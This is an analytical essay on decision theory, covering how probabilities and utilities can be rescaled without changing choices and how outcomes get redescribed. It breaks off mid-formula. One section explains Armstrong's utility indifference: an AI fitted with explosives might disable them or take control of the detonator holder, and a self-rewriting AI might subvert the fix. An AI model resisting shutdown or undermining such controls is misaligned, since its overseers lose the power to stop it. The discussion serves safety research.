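The cautious husband breaks Savage's fourth postulate because the size of the prize changes which event he prefers to bet on. He gives failure a probability of 1/2, and gives only 1/10 to the event that the operation succeeds and a one-in-five raffle ticket also wins. If the prize is $100, the raffle bet is worth 0.1 × 100 = 10 to him and the failure bet is worth 0.5 × √100 = 5, so he prefers the raffle bet. If the prize is $9, they are worth 0.9 and 1.5, so he prefers the failure bet. His bets therefore don't show which event he thinks is more likely. The ascetic breaks the third postulate because he prefers more money overall but less money if his wife dies.

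An onlooker who saw either pattern would at least know that something was wrong. The other two husbands satisfy all of Savage's postulates, and his method gives a definite but wrong probability for each.

### Why the same choices fit different beliefs

Expected utility uses probabilities and utilities only as products. If p_s is the probability of state s, and u_s(x) is the utility of getting x in that state, an act f is worth

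EU(f) = Σ p_s × u_s(f(s)), summed over the states s

Now pick any positive number k_s for each state. Multiply the utility in that state by k_s, and divide the probability by it. Each product stays as it was. The new probabilities may not add up to 1, so divide them all by their total, Z:

p′_s = p_s / (k_s Z) and u′_s = k_s × u_s, where Z = Σ p_s / k_s

EU′(f) = Σ p′_s × u′_s(f(s)) = EU(f) / Z

Every act's score has been divided by the same positive number, Z, so the ranking of acts can't change, and no choice between acts can distinguish the original agent from the rescaled one. For example, take two states with probabilities (1/2, 1/2) and a utility of x in both. Multiplying the utilities by 3/4 and 3/2 gives 3x/4 and 3x/2. Dividing the probabilities by the same numbers gives (2/3, 1/3), which already sum to 1, so Z = 1. The product of probability and utility in each state is x/2 before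 the change and remains x/2 after it, since 2/3 × 3x/4 = x/2 and 1/3 × 3x/2 = x/2.

Savage proved that there is only one probability measure among descriptions of the agent in which a consequence has the same utility in every state. Baccelli points out that the postulates guarantee that we can describe the agent that way, but give no reason to think that the description is the true one. The downhearted husband's choices, for example, fit probabilities of (2/3, 1/3) and a single utility of 3x/4. If we allow any state-dependent utility, we can safely infer only that he gives positive probability to any event on which he cares how a bet pays out.

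Mark Schervish, Teddy Seidenfeld and Joseph Kadane gave an example in *State-Dependent Utilities* (1990) that involves only money. A dollar buys 100 yen in the first of three states, 125 in the second and 150 in the third. An agent is indifferent between receiving a dollar only in the first state, only in the second or only in the third. If a dollar has the same utility in every state, she must consider the three states equally likely. But she can change money freely, so she is also indifferent between the equivalent amounts of yen. If a yen has the same utility in every state, then 100p₁ = 125p₂ = 150p₃, and the probabilities are about 0.41, 0.32 and 0.27.

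Dollars and yen can't both have constant utility when the exchange rate varies. If an economist in New York and one in Tokyo each assumed that their own currency had constant utility, which seems the most natural assumption, they would attribute different beliefs to the same woman based on the same choices.

Someone who only wants to predict her choices can ignore all this, because the products are enough. It matters when somebody wants the belief itself. Baccelli imagines asking a local expert who will win a foreign election. She is sure that one candidate will win, and she dreads it so much that no payment in that event would interest her, so her bets point to the other candidate. Drèze, returning to the subject in 2018, mentions the common view that a medical decision should combine the doctor's probabilities with the patient's utilities. Nobody can do that without first separating the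 doctor's probabilities from the doctor's own utilities. (Ramsey's method doesn't help either. Baccelli notes that it either lacks the means to express the problem or has the same problem.)

### Recovering the belief

Drèze had been working on a remedy since his 1958 doctoral dissertation. He proposed studying people who can influence the events they bet on. If an action changes the probabilities but not the utilities, comparing bets made under different actions can separate the two.

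Drèze illustrates this with a sailor who is about to cross from Bermuda to the Azores and can take a volunteer crew to reduce the risk of losing his mast. Suppose a storm is certain and will cause either minor damage or dismasting. The sailor gives these outcomes probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 if he sails alone, and 0.8 and 0.2 with a crew. An extra thousand dollars is worth 1 to him after minor damage and 2 after dismasting, when he has to buy a mast. His choices reveal only the products of these probabilities and values, which are 0.6 and 0.8 if he sails alone, and 0.8 and 0.4 with a crew.

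Let x be 1 divided by the worth of the money after minor damage, and y the same for dismasting. Multiplying each product by the right one of these turns it back into a probability, and the probabilities for each action must add up to 1:

0.6x + 0.8y = 1

0.8x + 0.4y = 1

The only solution is x = 1 and y = 0.5, so the money is worth 1 and 2, and the probability of dismasting if he sails alone is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. One action would have given only one equation for two unknowns. In Drèze's fuller version, the storm may also miss the route. The sailor's actions can't influence this, so the next day's weather forecast supplies the needed variation.

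The method assumes that having a crew on board doesn't change what money is worth to the sailor in each state. Drèze accepts that his conditions are strict and often won't hold. Mr Smith is a harder case because he can do nothing about the operation. Economists call this kind of influence over events moral hazard. In a later paper on the subject, Baccelli argues that even when someone has such influence, it is not, in general, enough to identify their beliefs.

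Edi Karni and David Schmeidler instead asked people for preferences that no real choice could reveal. Mr Smith might compare two imaginary lotteries. In one, he has an even chance of living with his wife and getting $40 or living without her and getting no money. In the other, he has an even chance of living with her and getting no money or living without her and getting $80. If he is indifferent between them, a dollar is worth half as much to him without her. In his real bets, he treats a dollar paid if she survives as worth two dollars paid if she dies. The difference in what a dollar is worth to him fully explains that ratio, so he must think she is equally likely to survive or die.

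Nobody can offer him these lotteries, so he has to say what he would want if his wife's chances were whatever the experimenter stipulated. In some of the comparisons, her chances differ between the two options. Baccelli thinks any complete solution has to use preferences that go beyond choices. Even then, the devastated husband's probability stays unknown. The method can show only that he ignores bets on failure because money would mean nothing to him, not because he thinks failure is impossible.

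Tsakas goes back to ordinary bets but adds another uncertain event to bet on. A woman's husband is paralysed and may recover within a year. She learns that he has an even chance of getting an experimental drug or a placebo, and she cares which he gets only because of its effect on his health. Money is therefore worth the same to her in "recovered with the drug" as in "recovered with the placebo", so bets between those two reveal how likely she thinks each is relative to the other. The same goes for the two cases in which he stays paralysed.

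Suppose these bets show that she would think it 3/4 likely that he had the drug if he recovered, and 1/3 likely if he didn't. Let r be her overall probability of recovery. The chance of getting the drug is one half, so

(3/4)r + (1/3)(1 − r) = 1/2

and r = 0.4. Her probability of recovery without the drug is then 0.4 × 1/4 ÷ 1/2 = 0.2. This is the belief she would have had if there had been no trial. The method needs her bets and also the assumption that she has no stake in the treatment itself. Tsakas presents it as replacing an assumption that is hard to defend with one that is easier to defend, which seems right, but it doesn't get beliefs out of behaviour alone.

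### Jeffrey and Bolker

Richard Jeffrey's *The Logic of Decision* (1965) has no impossible acts because it has no separate list of consequences. Acts, states and outcomes are all propositions, and each proposition that the agent considers possible has both a probability and a desirability. The desirability of a proposition is how welcome the news would be that it is true. Schwarz, in *A note on the scaling of desirability*, states the central rule. If A and B can't both be true, then

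U(A or B) = U(A) × P(A | A or B) + U(B) × P(B | A or B)

Suppose Anna values a trip to the sea at 10 and a trip to the museum at 5. She hears that her friends will take her to one or the other, and she thinks the museum is three times as likely. The news is worth 0.25 × 10 + 0.75 × 5 = 6.25 to her. If she then hears that the museum may be closed, the value of "the sea or the museum" goes up, although her tastes haven't changed. Schwarz suggests removing the effect of belief by looking only at maximally specific propositions, which leave no question open. But Jeffrey's theory in its standard mathematical form has no such propositions, because every proposition divides into more specific ones.

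The mathematician Ethan Bolker supplied that form by working out which rankings of propositions come from some probability and some desirability that together obey Jeffrey's rule. His *The Logic of Decision* (1998), notes for a symposium in Jeffrey's honour, gives the main condition: if A and B are incompatible and the agent prefers A to B, then "A or B" must lie between them. A second condition, impartiality, lets us compare probabilities. Suppose A and B are equally desirable, and C is incompatible with both and worse than either. If "A or C" is as good as "B or C", then A and B must be equally probable, because they offset C by the same amount. Impartiality requires that this test give the same answer whichever C we use.

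These conditions don't fix a unique pair of functions. If P and U represent an agent's preferences, so do

P′ = P(cU + d) and U′ = (aU + b) / (cU + d)

as long as the four numbers a, b, c and d satisfy three conditions:

- ad − bc > 0
- cU(X) + d > 0 for every proposition X that the agent considers possible
- cU(T) + d = 1, where T is a proposition that is true whatever happens

The second condition keeps the new probabilities positive, and the third makes them add up to 1. The first keeps the ranking the right way up, because for any two propositions X and Y

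U′(X) − U′(Y) = (ad − bc)(U(X) − U(Y)) / [(cU(X) + d)(cU(Y) + d)]

and everything on the right except U(X) − U(Y) is positive. Jeffrey's averaging rule also survives. Rearranged, it says that P × U adds up over incompatible propositions, just as P does. Since P′ = c(P × U) + dP and P′ × U′ = a(P × U) + bP, both of those add up in the same way.

Take two equally likely propositions, one worth 1 and the other −1, that between them cover every possibility. Let a = 1, b = 0, c = 0.5 and d = 1. The new probabilities are 0.5 × 1.5 = 0.75 and 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The new desirabilities are 1/1.5 = 2/3 and −1/0.5 = −2. On the first description the agent sees an even chance of something good or equally bad. On the second, the good result is three times as likely, but the bad one is three times as far from zero. Both descriptions put the value of T at 0, and both give the same order of preference. (For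 these constants to be allowed, nothing more specific that the agent considers possible can be worth −2 or less.)

If c is zero, the probabilities stay the same and only the zero and unit of utility change, as in von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem. A nonzero c also changes the probabilities, but it allows less freedom than in the case of Mr Smith's onlooker, where each state can have its own factor. In Bolker's result the factor depends only on how desirable a proposition is, so the ratio of probabilities between two equally desirable propositions stays the same. If desirabilities have neither an upper nor a lower limit, c must be zero, because a positive c would make some probabilities negative at the bottom of the scale and a negative c would do the same at the top.

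Under Jeffrey's rule, an agent values an act by the news it brings, which suits evidential decision theorists. Joyce (1999) proved a theorem like Bolker's for beliefs and preferences under a supposition, which causal decision theorists can also use. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (London and Mohseni, 2025) extends the framework to agents who refine their values as well as their beliefs. It also takes the theorem that free information is worth having and proves a counterpart for values.

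### Demski on probability and value

Vladimir Nesov pointed out in 2009 that one can mix probability and utility in different ways and still express the same preferences. Scott Garrabrant then found a way to draw this, and the AI alignment researcher Abram Demski explains it in *Probability Is Real, and Value Is Complex* (2018). Each proposition is an arrow from the origin of a graph. The arrow's horizontal length is the proposition's probability, P, and its vertical length is P × U, where U is the proposition's utility, so its slope is U. When A and B are incompatible, the arrow for "A or B" is the arrow for A followed by the arrow for B. Rotating the whole picture changes every horizontal length, and therefore every probability, but an agent that prefers steeper arrows keeps the same preferences, provided that all the arrows stay on one side of some line through the origin.

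Demski's example is a fork in a road. In Left World, the left path leads to a golden city (worth 1) and the right path to bandits (−1). In Right World, the right path leads to a pleasant village (0.5) and the left path to a swamp (−0.5). The agent thinks the two worlds are equally likely and doesn't yet know which path it will take. Demski rotates the picture by 30 degrees. Bolker's formulas with a = 1, b = 0, c = −0.5 and d = 1 have a similar effect and give simpler numbers.

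| Proposition | P | U | P′ | U′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left path, Left World | 0.25 | 1 | 0.125 | 2 |
| Right path, Left World | 0.25 | −1 | 0.375 | −0.67 |
| Left path, Right World | 0.25 | −0.5 | 0.3125 | −0.4 |
| Right path, Right World | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.1875 | 0.67 |

Before the change, going left is worth 0.25 and going right is worth −0.25. Afterwards they are worth about 0.29 and −0.22, so the agent still goes left, but its beliefs have changed. It used to consider the two worlds equally likely whichever path it took. Now it gives Left World a probability of 2/7 if it goes left and 2/3 if it goes right, as if its choice of path were evidence about where the golden city is.

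Demski concludes that probability and utility are "inextricably intertwined", and that it becomes more natural to think of a probability as a measure of how much the agent cares about what happens in a given world. One reader of the post called this a neat mathematical trick and asked why it should be anything more. Another preferred the approach of the physicist E. T. Jaynes, who justified probabilities by the consistency of beliefs before bringing in utility. A third pointed out that an agent rules out the second description if it believes that its path has nothing to do with which world it is in. Demski agreed that the correlation between path and world is weird, but replied that it follows from Jeffrey and Bolker's axioms, and that axioms like Savage's are "cheating" when they exclude it.

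The third objection seems strongest to me only if we assume the agent already has a rulebook.

A causal decision theorist who adopted the new numbers but ignored the correlation would sometimes choose differently than before, so the second description works only for an agent that treats its choice of path as evidence about the world.

One reader offered a case from finance in which people adjust probabilities to account for differences in value. Suppose a boom and a recession are equally likely, but a dollar is worth twice as much to investors in a recession. They will pay twice as much for a promise of a dollar in a recession as for the same promise in a boom. Traders can price both promises by treating a dollar as equally valuable in either case and giving the recession a probability of 2/3. These adjusted probabilities are called the risk-neutral measure. They are useful for setting prices,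 but a government planning for unemployment would still want to know that the actual chance of a recession is one half.

In *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* (2020), Demski goes further and argues that an agent may not need a utility function. He criticizes the view that a utility function scores complete descriptions of the universe in the terms of fundamental physics. People cared about their friends long before anyone had heard of quarks, and an agent whose utility function was about particles would have to rewrite it whenever its theory of physics changed. The view also requires that the agent can compute the function. Suppose the utility is 1 if anyone ever presses a certain button and 0 if nobody does. After any number of days without a press, someone might still press it tomorrow, so no finite record of an unpressed button determines the utility. In Jeffrey's theory, the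 agent doesn't need complete descriptions of the universe. It assigns desirabilities directly to propositions such as "nobody has pressed the button this week", and revises them as it learns.

Critics replied that a utility function can be about people and other everyday things rather than particles, and that the agent can learn physics as a more detailed account of how those things behave. They also doubted that Jeffrey's theory solves the problem of computation. Suppose someone picks a computer program at random and presses the button if the program ever halts. No method can compute the probability that the button will be pressed, so the agent can't compute the desirability of leaving it alone either. Demski answered that the theory should allow any consistent preferences people might have, including a wish for beautiful things to exist where nobody will see them, which is hard to tie to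 any fixed list of objects.

### Utility indifference

A designer can also use this trade-off by changing an agent's values to make it act as if it had a different belief. In *Utility indifference*, Armstrong (2010) imagines an AI whose motives nobody fully understands, with explosives attached in case it turns against people. A clever AI would try to disable the explosives or take control of whoever holds the detonator. Armstrong wants to remove the AI's reason for doing so without understanding the rest of its utility function.

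Let X be a random event, such as a quantum measurement, that returns 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. If it returns 1, the explosives almost certainly go off. Let E be the set of possible worlds that share one history up to the measurement, let E₁ and E₀ be the worlds in E where X returns 1 and 0, and let U(E₁) and U(E₀) be the expected utilities given each result. Armstrong replaces the original utility u with a corrected utility v:

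v = u in the worlds of E₀

v = u − U(E₁) + U(E₀) in the worlds of E₁

Worlds where the measurement never happens keep their original utility. The worlds in E₁ now have an average utility of U(E₁) − U(E₁) + U(E₀) = U(E₀), the same as the worlds in E₀.

Suppose the AI can cut the wire to the explosives before the measurement, at a cost of 1, and p is one half.

| Action before the measurement | u if X = 0 | u if X = 1 | Expected u | Expected v |
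|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the wire | 10 | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| Cut the wire | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 |

With u, the AI cuts the wire. With v, being blown up counts as 10 if the AI left the wire alone, so it avoids the effort of cutting it. The correction must differ between histories to have this effect, and here it is +10 if the AI leaves the wire and 0 if it cuts it. Adding the same number to every world where X = 1 would not have changed the AI's choice, because both actions would have gained equally.

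For any history, the expected value of v before the measurement is

(1 − p) × U(E₀) + p × U(E₀) = U(E₀)

and p has dropped out. Armstrong proves that the AI's decisions before X are therefore the same for every value of p. They are also the decisions of an AI that kept the original utility u but was certain that X would return 0. If someone offered the corrected AI a bet that paid a cent on 0 and cost it everything on 1, it would accept. An onlooker who read its beliefs off its bets would say that it considered 1 impossible, while its own forecasts would still put the probability at one half.

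The two AIs' choices match only until X is measured. If X returns 1 and the explosives fail, the corrected AI has had the same number added to the utility of every world it still considers possible, so it continues to pursue its original aims with an accurate picture of what has happened. An AI that had been certain X would return 0 would have no coherent way to update on the result. This is a good reason to change an AI's values rather than its beliefs.

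Armstrong's method requires access to u and the ability to edit it. He prefers a quantum measurement to a coin toss because p should stay fixed, and because an AI that worked out the result in advance would have to divide zero by zero to calculate the correction. Indifference is also weaker than wanting the explosives to work, since an indifferent AI would cut the wire if that saved it some effort. An AI that can rewrite itself might keep the correction but undermine its purpose, for example by raising the value of defecting in worlds where the measurement never takes place.

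### When the designer writes both parts

An onlooker has to infer Mr Smith's probabilities and utilities from his bets alone, but a designer can read the ones she wrote. The ambiguity is a problem for her only if she has to estimate both from someone else's behaviour, as in some methods for learning rewards from human choices.

But the designer does have to keep track of which numbers are probabilities and which are values. Suppose two robots are unsure whether a bridge is open. The first gives open and closed a probability of 1/2 each and assigns a payoff of x a value of x in both states. The second gives open a probability of 2/3 and closed 1/3, and assigns the same payoff a value of 3x/4 if the bridge is open and 3x/2 if it is closed. As shown earlier, the two robots make the same choices. They continue to do so as they learn, if both update by Bayes' rule on the same evidence, because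 in each state the evidence multiplies both robots' products of probability and value by the same amount.

Now the designer gets a reliable survey and overwrites both robots' probabilities with 0.9 for open and 0.1 for closed. Each robot must choose between a job that pays 1 if the bridge is open and a job that pays 6 if it is closed. For the first robot the jobs are worth 0.9 and 0.6, so it takes the first job. For the second robot they are worth 0.9 × 0.75 = 0.675 and 0.1 × 9 = 0.9, so it takes the second job. No earlier choice could have revealed the difference between the robots, but the designer could have found it by comparing their stated probabilities with a record of how often the bridge was open.

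## What counts as a consequence, 1988 to 2017

Savage answered two counterexamples by saying that the consequences needed a fuller description. In one, a picnicker stopped preferring a bathing suit to a tennis racket. In the other, money lost half its value to Mr Smith when his wife died. Utility theory allows this answer because it sets no limit on what may count as a consequence. But if its defenders can add a detail to the consequences every time somebody finds a counterexample, it is hard to see what behaviour could count against the theory.

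### Hammond's decision trees

A decision tree is a diagram of a choice that unfolds in steps. At some branch points the agent chooses, at others the outcome is random with known probabilities, and at others an uncertain state of the world is revealed. Every path ends in a consequence. The economist Peter Hammond used these trees in *Consequentialist Foundations for Expected Utility* (1988) to derive expected utility from the idea that only consequences matter.

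Decision theorists usually state that idea loosely. *Consequentialism in dynamic games*, for example, describes it as the assumption that a person evaluates an act only by the consequences it may bring about. Hammond made it precise by defining an agent's behaviour as consequentialist if the consequences she ends up choosing depend only on which ones the decision tree makes available, not on the tree's shape. He also assumed consistency in subtrees, which means that an agent partway through a tree does what she would do if the rest of the tree were the whole problem.

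Suppose Clara prefers £3,000 for certain to an 80% chance of £4,000, but prefers a 20% chance of £4,000 to a 25% chance of £3,000. These preferences break von Neumann and Morgenstern's independence axiom. Mixing a 75% chance of nothing into the certain £3,000 gives a 25% chance of £3,000, and mixing it into the 80% chance of £4,000 gives a 20% chance of £4,000. Under the axiom, making the same change to both options should not reverse her preference.

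Clara now faces two decision trees. In the first, she chooses at the start between a 20% chance of £4,000 and a 25% chance of £3,000, and she picks the chance of £4,000. In the second, a chance event comes before her choice. Three times in four she gets nothing, and otherwise she chooses between £3,000 for certain and an 80% chance of £4,000. If she gets to choose, she will take the £3,000, so from the start she has a 25% chance of £3,000. She could have had a 20% chance of £4,000 instead, since 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.2. Both trees offer the same prospects, but she ends up with a different one in each, so her behaviour isn't consequentialist in Hammond's sense.

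According to the abstract on the University of Warwick's website, the assumptions imply that the agent's behaviour reveals a preference ordering that satisfies independence and a new form of the sure-thing principle. If the behaviour is also continuous, the agent must maximise expected utility. Other assumptions that Hammond considers plausible then imply that she has subjective probabilities and follows Bayes' rule. Hammond later replaced consequentialist behaviour in the argument with a rule that the agent must avoid regrettable consequences she could have predicted.

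Clara might reply that she can plan for the £4,000 at the start and stick to the plan when the time comes, which means rejecting consistency in subtrees. Or she might deny that the two trees have the same consequences. If she turned down a certain £3,000 and got nothing, she would blame herself for years, whereas she would soon forget losing on a long shot. Only one of the trees can then end in "nothing, and it was my own fault", so she never made two different choices from the same set.

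Hammond takes the domain of consequences as given, and his argument doesn't settle what belongs in it. We can't tell whether Clara has broken his rule until somebody decides whether self-blame counts as a consequence.

### Sen's polite guest

The economist Amartya Sen made the choice of description a subject in its own right. One of his examples is a guest who always takes the second-largest slice of cake. He takes the middle slice when the plate holds a large, a middle and a small one, but takes the small slice when the plate holds only the middle and small ones.

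He looks inconsistent if we consider only the slices, because he took the middle slice when he could have had the small one, and then took the small slice when he could have had the middle one. This violates the weak axiom of revealed preference, a standard condition in economics. Under this axiom, someone who chooses x when y is available never chooses y from another set of options that includes x.

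The inconsistency disappears if "taking the largest slice" is part of the outcome. Suppose the slices are worth 3, 2 and 1 to him as cake, and the embarrassment of taking the largest one on the plate subtracts 2.5.

| On the plate | Large | Middle | Small | He takes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 0.5 | 2 | 1 | Middle |
| Middle and small | – | −0.5 | 1 | Small |
| Large and small | 0.5 | – | 1 | Small |
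| Large and middle | 0.5 | 2 | – | Middle |

He maximises the same utility function throughout. The middle slice is worth 2 when a larger one is beside it and −0.5 when there isn't one, because those are two different outcomes.

Sen's terms for the two ways of describing a choice are culmination outcomes and comprehensive outcomes. A culmination outcome is only what the person ends up with, such as a slice of cake of a certain size. A comprehensive outcome also includes how she came to have it. The difference can matter when lives are at stake, as in Bernard Williams's story of Jim, which Gray retells in *Optimization and Maximization*. An executioner is about to shoot twenty prisoners but will let the others go if Jim shoots one of them. Jim refuses, and the executioner shoots all twenty. If we count only the dead, Jim chose twenty deaths over one. If the outcome includes who fired, he chose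 twenty killings by someone else over one by himself, and a person could consistently prefer that, whether or not it is right.

*Maximization and the Act of Choice* (Sen, 1997) gives two reasons why the act of choosing can matter to someone who maximises. People may care about the process, including who does the choosing, as Jim does. They may also have to choose before they have made up their minds. For example, someone who can't rank two job offers still has to reply to both employers. Sen therefore lets a maximiser pick any option if she considers no other better, even if she can't say that it is at least as good as all the others.

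### Maurice's holiday

The philosopher John Broome was more worried about where such redescription would stop. In *Weighing Goods* (1991), he imagines a man called Maurice. Filipović (2024) goes through Maurice's choices in detail in *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes*. Maurice would rather stay at home than visit Rome, because cities bore him, and would rather visit Rome than go mountaineering, because mountains frighten him. But given a choice between mountaineering and staying at home, he goes mountaineering, because he thinks staying at home would be cowardly. He doesn't think it cowardly to choose Rome over the mountains, because he sees that choice as cultured.

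Maurice prefers home to Rome, Rome to the mountains, and the mountains to home, which violates transitivity. His preferences also violate Hammond's assumption, because he chooses differently in two situations that offer the same three holidays. In the first, he must either settle on home now or choose later between Rome and the mountains. He foresees that he would later pick Rome, so he settles on home. In the second, he must either settle on Rome now or choose later between the mountains and home. He foresees that he would later pick the mountains, so he settles on Rome.

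Yet Maurice has sensible reasons for everything he does. The obvious fix is to split "home" into two outcomes, depending on whether he has just turned down the mountains. His ranking from best to worst is then home without cowardice, Rome, the mountains, and home as a coward. We could score these 4, 3, 2 and 1, and every choice he makes follows from the scores.

But the same repair can remove any circle of preferences, so transitivity no longer rules anything out. Filipović's example is Herb, an investor who cares only about returns. He prefers Fiat shares to Renault and Renault to Volkswagen, but Volkswagen to Fiat, because he hates the idea of Fiat when Volkswagen is on offer. Nothing about the companies explains this. If we split "Fiat" into "Fiat when the alternative is Renault" and "Fiat when the alternative is Volkswagen", and put the first at the top of his ranking and the second at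 the bottom, his preferences are no longer circular.

A traditional defence of transitivity is that people with intransitive preferences can be made to lose money. As Filipović points out, this argument works only if we have already decided to describe outcomes as tradable goods. Suppose Maurice has a ticket to Rome. A trader could charge him a small fee to swap it for a week at home, another to swap that for the mountains, and a third to swap the mountains for Rome, leaving him where he started with less money. But Maurice could answer that each fee bought him something, such as relief from being a coward, much as people pay for a fairground ride that ends where it began.

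### Broome's limits and the replies

Broome allows two outcomes to count as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. He calls such a difference a justifier. If staying at home really would be cowardly when the mountains are on offer, that makes the week at home worse, and Maurice may count it as a separate outcome. Herb's dislike of seeing Fiat next to Volkswagen doesn't affect the value of the shares, so he may not make a similar distinction. Broome also gives an equivalent rule, under which Herb may distinguish the two kinds of Fiat but must be indifferent between them.

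A moderate Humean, named after the philosopher David Hume, thinks that no single preference is irrational and that reason forbids only inconsistent combinations. Broome argues that this position is unstable. If the Humean lets people divide outcomes however they like, no combination of practical preferences is inconsistent. If she restricts how they divide outcomes, she has to say that some preferences are irrational in themselves, such as Herb's preference for one kind of Fiat over the other.

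James Dreier tried to defend the Humean in 1996. He noticed that splitting "home" gives Maurice an extra preference. If Maurice prefers home without cowardice to Rome, and Rome to the mountains, transitivity requires him to prefer home without cowardice to the mountains. He can never act on that preference, because staying at home is cowardly when the alternative is the mountains. But he can imagine the choice and say what he would want. If he wouldn't want to stay at home even then, his preferences are intransitive, so transitivity still rules out some sets of preferences.

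Mamou (2018), in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*, objects that Dreier's test checks for the wrong thing. His Mauricette makes the same choices as Maurice but for different reasons. She prefers skiing in the mountains to staying home, and Rome to skiing. But she is sensitive about her country's old rivalry with Italy, and going to Rome makes her homesick if she could have stayed home. Her choices make as much sense as Maurice's, although she has no reason to prefer any kind of week at home to skiing. Dreier could check all her imaginary preferences instead of that one, but Mamou thinks this asks too much of people. Filipović makes the opposite objection, that Herb could easily pass. Herb would only need to prefer Fiat-next-to-Renault to Volkswagen, which would be no odder than his other preferences.

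Mamou thinks decision theory assumes from the start that the description of a problem includes everything relevant to the agent, and that whether the description is good is a question for a separate theory. This seems right as an account of what Savage was doing, but it doesn't help with Herb, since the neighbouring share is extremely relevant to him.

Filipović doubts that any limit will work. If the agent's own interests determine what counts as a difference, nearly everything is allowed. Otherwise we need a theory of which interests are reasonable, and that theory soon runs into hard cases. Suppose Maurice avoids staying at home because he would feel silly, rather than cowardly, watching a documentary about mountains after refusing to climb one. It isn't clear whether feeling silly makes the week worse in Broome's sense. To find out, we seem to have to ask whether it is rational for Maurice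 to mind, which is what the rule was supposed to tell us. Filipović suggests leaving the outcomes alone and accepting that transitivity is required in some areas of life but not in others. It would then apply to Herb's investments but not to Maurice's holidays, and we would no longer have a single standard for all decisions.

### Turning duties into outcomes

Moral philosophers have used the same freedom to redescribe theories that seem unrelated to outcomes. Consequentialism is the view that an action is right if and only if it has the best outcome. Critics offer cases in which the best outcome seems to require something terrible, such as a judge convicting an innocent man to prevent a riot. A consequentialist can reply that the conviction is itself part of the outcome, and that a world where a judge does this is worse than one with a riot.

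Philosophers "consequentialise" a moral theory by counting whatever features of an action the theory treats as relevant among the action's consequences, a method Dreier described in 1993. If the theory forbids breaking promises, a broken promise counts as a bad consequence. In *Consequentializing moral theories* (2007), Portmore argues that any plausible theory can be turned into a ranking of outcomes that gives the same verdicts as the original theory.

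The weight given to a broken promise depends on the theory. To represent an absolute prohibition, Dreier makes a broken promise count for more than any amount of everything else. This gives a valid ranking of outcomes, but a von Neumann-Morgenstern utility function can't always represent it. Suppose keeping a promise on a sunny day is best, keeping it in the rain is next, and breaking it is worst. If any risk of breaking the promise, even one in a billion, is worse than rain, then no gamble between the best and worst outcomes is exactly as good as the middle one, which violates the continuity axiom. A theory can therefore be consequentialist about known outcomes and still have no expected utility to maximise under uncertainty.

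Dreier later gave the name Extensional Equivalence Thesis to the claim that every plausible moral view has a consequentialist equivalent that agrees with it about every act. *Consequentializing and Its Consequences* treats whether we should recast a theory in consequentialist form, if we can, as the more important question. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes three consequentialising projects with different motives, and notes that many objections apply to only some of them.

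### Brown's three conditions

Brown (2011), in *Consequentialize This*, argues that some familiar theories can't be recast as consequentialist. He makes recasting them as easy as he can by defining "the good" simply as the thing that ought to be maximised. Consequentialism then amounts to the claim that "the thing that ought to be maximised ought to be maximised". This could still be false, because there may be nothing that we always ought to maximise. Brown compares it with the old chemical theory that burning things release a substance called phlogiston. "The thing released by combustion is released by combustion" also sounds true by definition, but it is false because combustion doesn't release any such thing.

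In Brown's model, a choice situation consists of an agent i and a finite set A of possible worlds, one for each action open to her. A moral theory is a function R that picks out the worlds R_i(A) that she may rightly bring about. The theory is consequentialist if there is exactly one complete ranking of worlds such that, in every situation, R picks all and only the top-ranked worlds. Brown proves that this is equivalent to three conditions together:

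- Agent neutrality: R_i(A) = R_j(A) for any two agents i and j.
- No moral dilemmas: R_i(A) is never empty.
- Dominance: if x is right and y is wrong in one situation, y is never right in any situation where x is available.

A theory of rights can easily fail to be agent-neutral. Suppose you violate someone's right in one world and I violate someone's right in another. If the theory requires each of us to avoid violating rights ourselves, it requires you to bring about the world where I commit the violation and me to bring about the world where you do. No single ranking of the two worlds is consistent with both requirements.

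An absolute ban on violating rights can break the condition on dilemmas, because an agent who can't avoid violating some right has no permissible option. Brown argues that a consequentialist can't allow for this with an incomplete ranking, in which no option is at least as good as all the others. An option is still one of the best if no other is better, so a consequentialist has to permit it, much as Sen does. Brown compares this to a guide who promises a visitor a sight second to none in Britain and takes him to Salisbury Cathedral. If Stonehenge is neither more impressive, nor less, nor equally so, the visitor has no complaint.

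Dominance excludes theories that require only good enough results. Suppose an action is right if it produces at least 80% of the well-being that any alternative would, and two of the options produce 100 and 80. If a third option produces 120, the threshold is 96, so 100 is right and 80 is wrong. If the third produces 60, the threshold is 80 and both are right. Sen's guest also violates dominance if we describe his options only by the size of the slice. He takes the middle slice over the small one when there are three, but takes the small one when only those two are offered.

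A defender of consequentialising would want to put the agent or the alternatives into the ranking, as we did for the guest. Brown considers ranking pairs of a world and an agent, so that "this world, for me" can rank differently from "this world, for you". He objects that such a ranking is never unique. I only ever choose between worlds for me, so we could move all your worlds up or down relative to mine without changing any verdict. There would then be many things to maximise, and no single one would be the good. That matters if consequentialism requires a single good, as Brown thinks it does. Portmore wants only a ranking that gives the right verdicts, and he could accept several.

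Brown's result also requires the same world to be available in different situations. He admits that if the worlds you could choose never overlapped with the worlds I could choose, agent neutrality would exclude nothing. Dominance would also exclude nothing if the description of each world included the options the agent turned down, since no world would then appear in two different sets of options. His model avoids this by treating every combination of an agent and a set of worlds as a possible choice, including some he accepts nobody could face.

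Brown thinks it is good news for consequentialists that not every moral theory can be consequentialised, because this shows that their view has content. *The Consequentializing Argument Against...Consequentializing?* (2022) goes further and argues that even Aristotelian virtue ethics and Kantian ethics cannot be recast as consequentialist. It requires the recast theory to be a substantive form of consequentialism as well as to give the same verdicts as the original.

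In 2017, Franz Dietrich and Christian List proposed representing a moral theory by two components instead of a ranking of outcomes. The first specifies which properties of the options matter in each context, and the second ranks bundles of those properties. For the guest, the properties would be the size of the slice and whether it is the largest on the plate. This representation makes the same predictions as a ranking of comprehensive outcomes, but it also shows when two theories agree about every act for different reasons, which consequentialising hides. For example, one theory may forbid a lie because it is a lie, and another because it always does harm.

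### What maximisation still predicts

The charge of emptiness is correct if there are no limits at all. Suppose every outcome records both the option x that the agent took and the whole set A that she took it from. For any pattern of choice whatever, define

U(x, A) = 1 if she would choose x from A, and 0 otherwise

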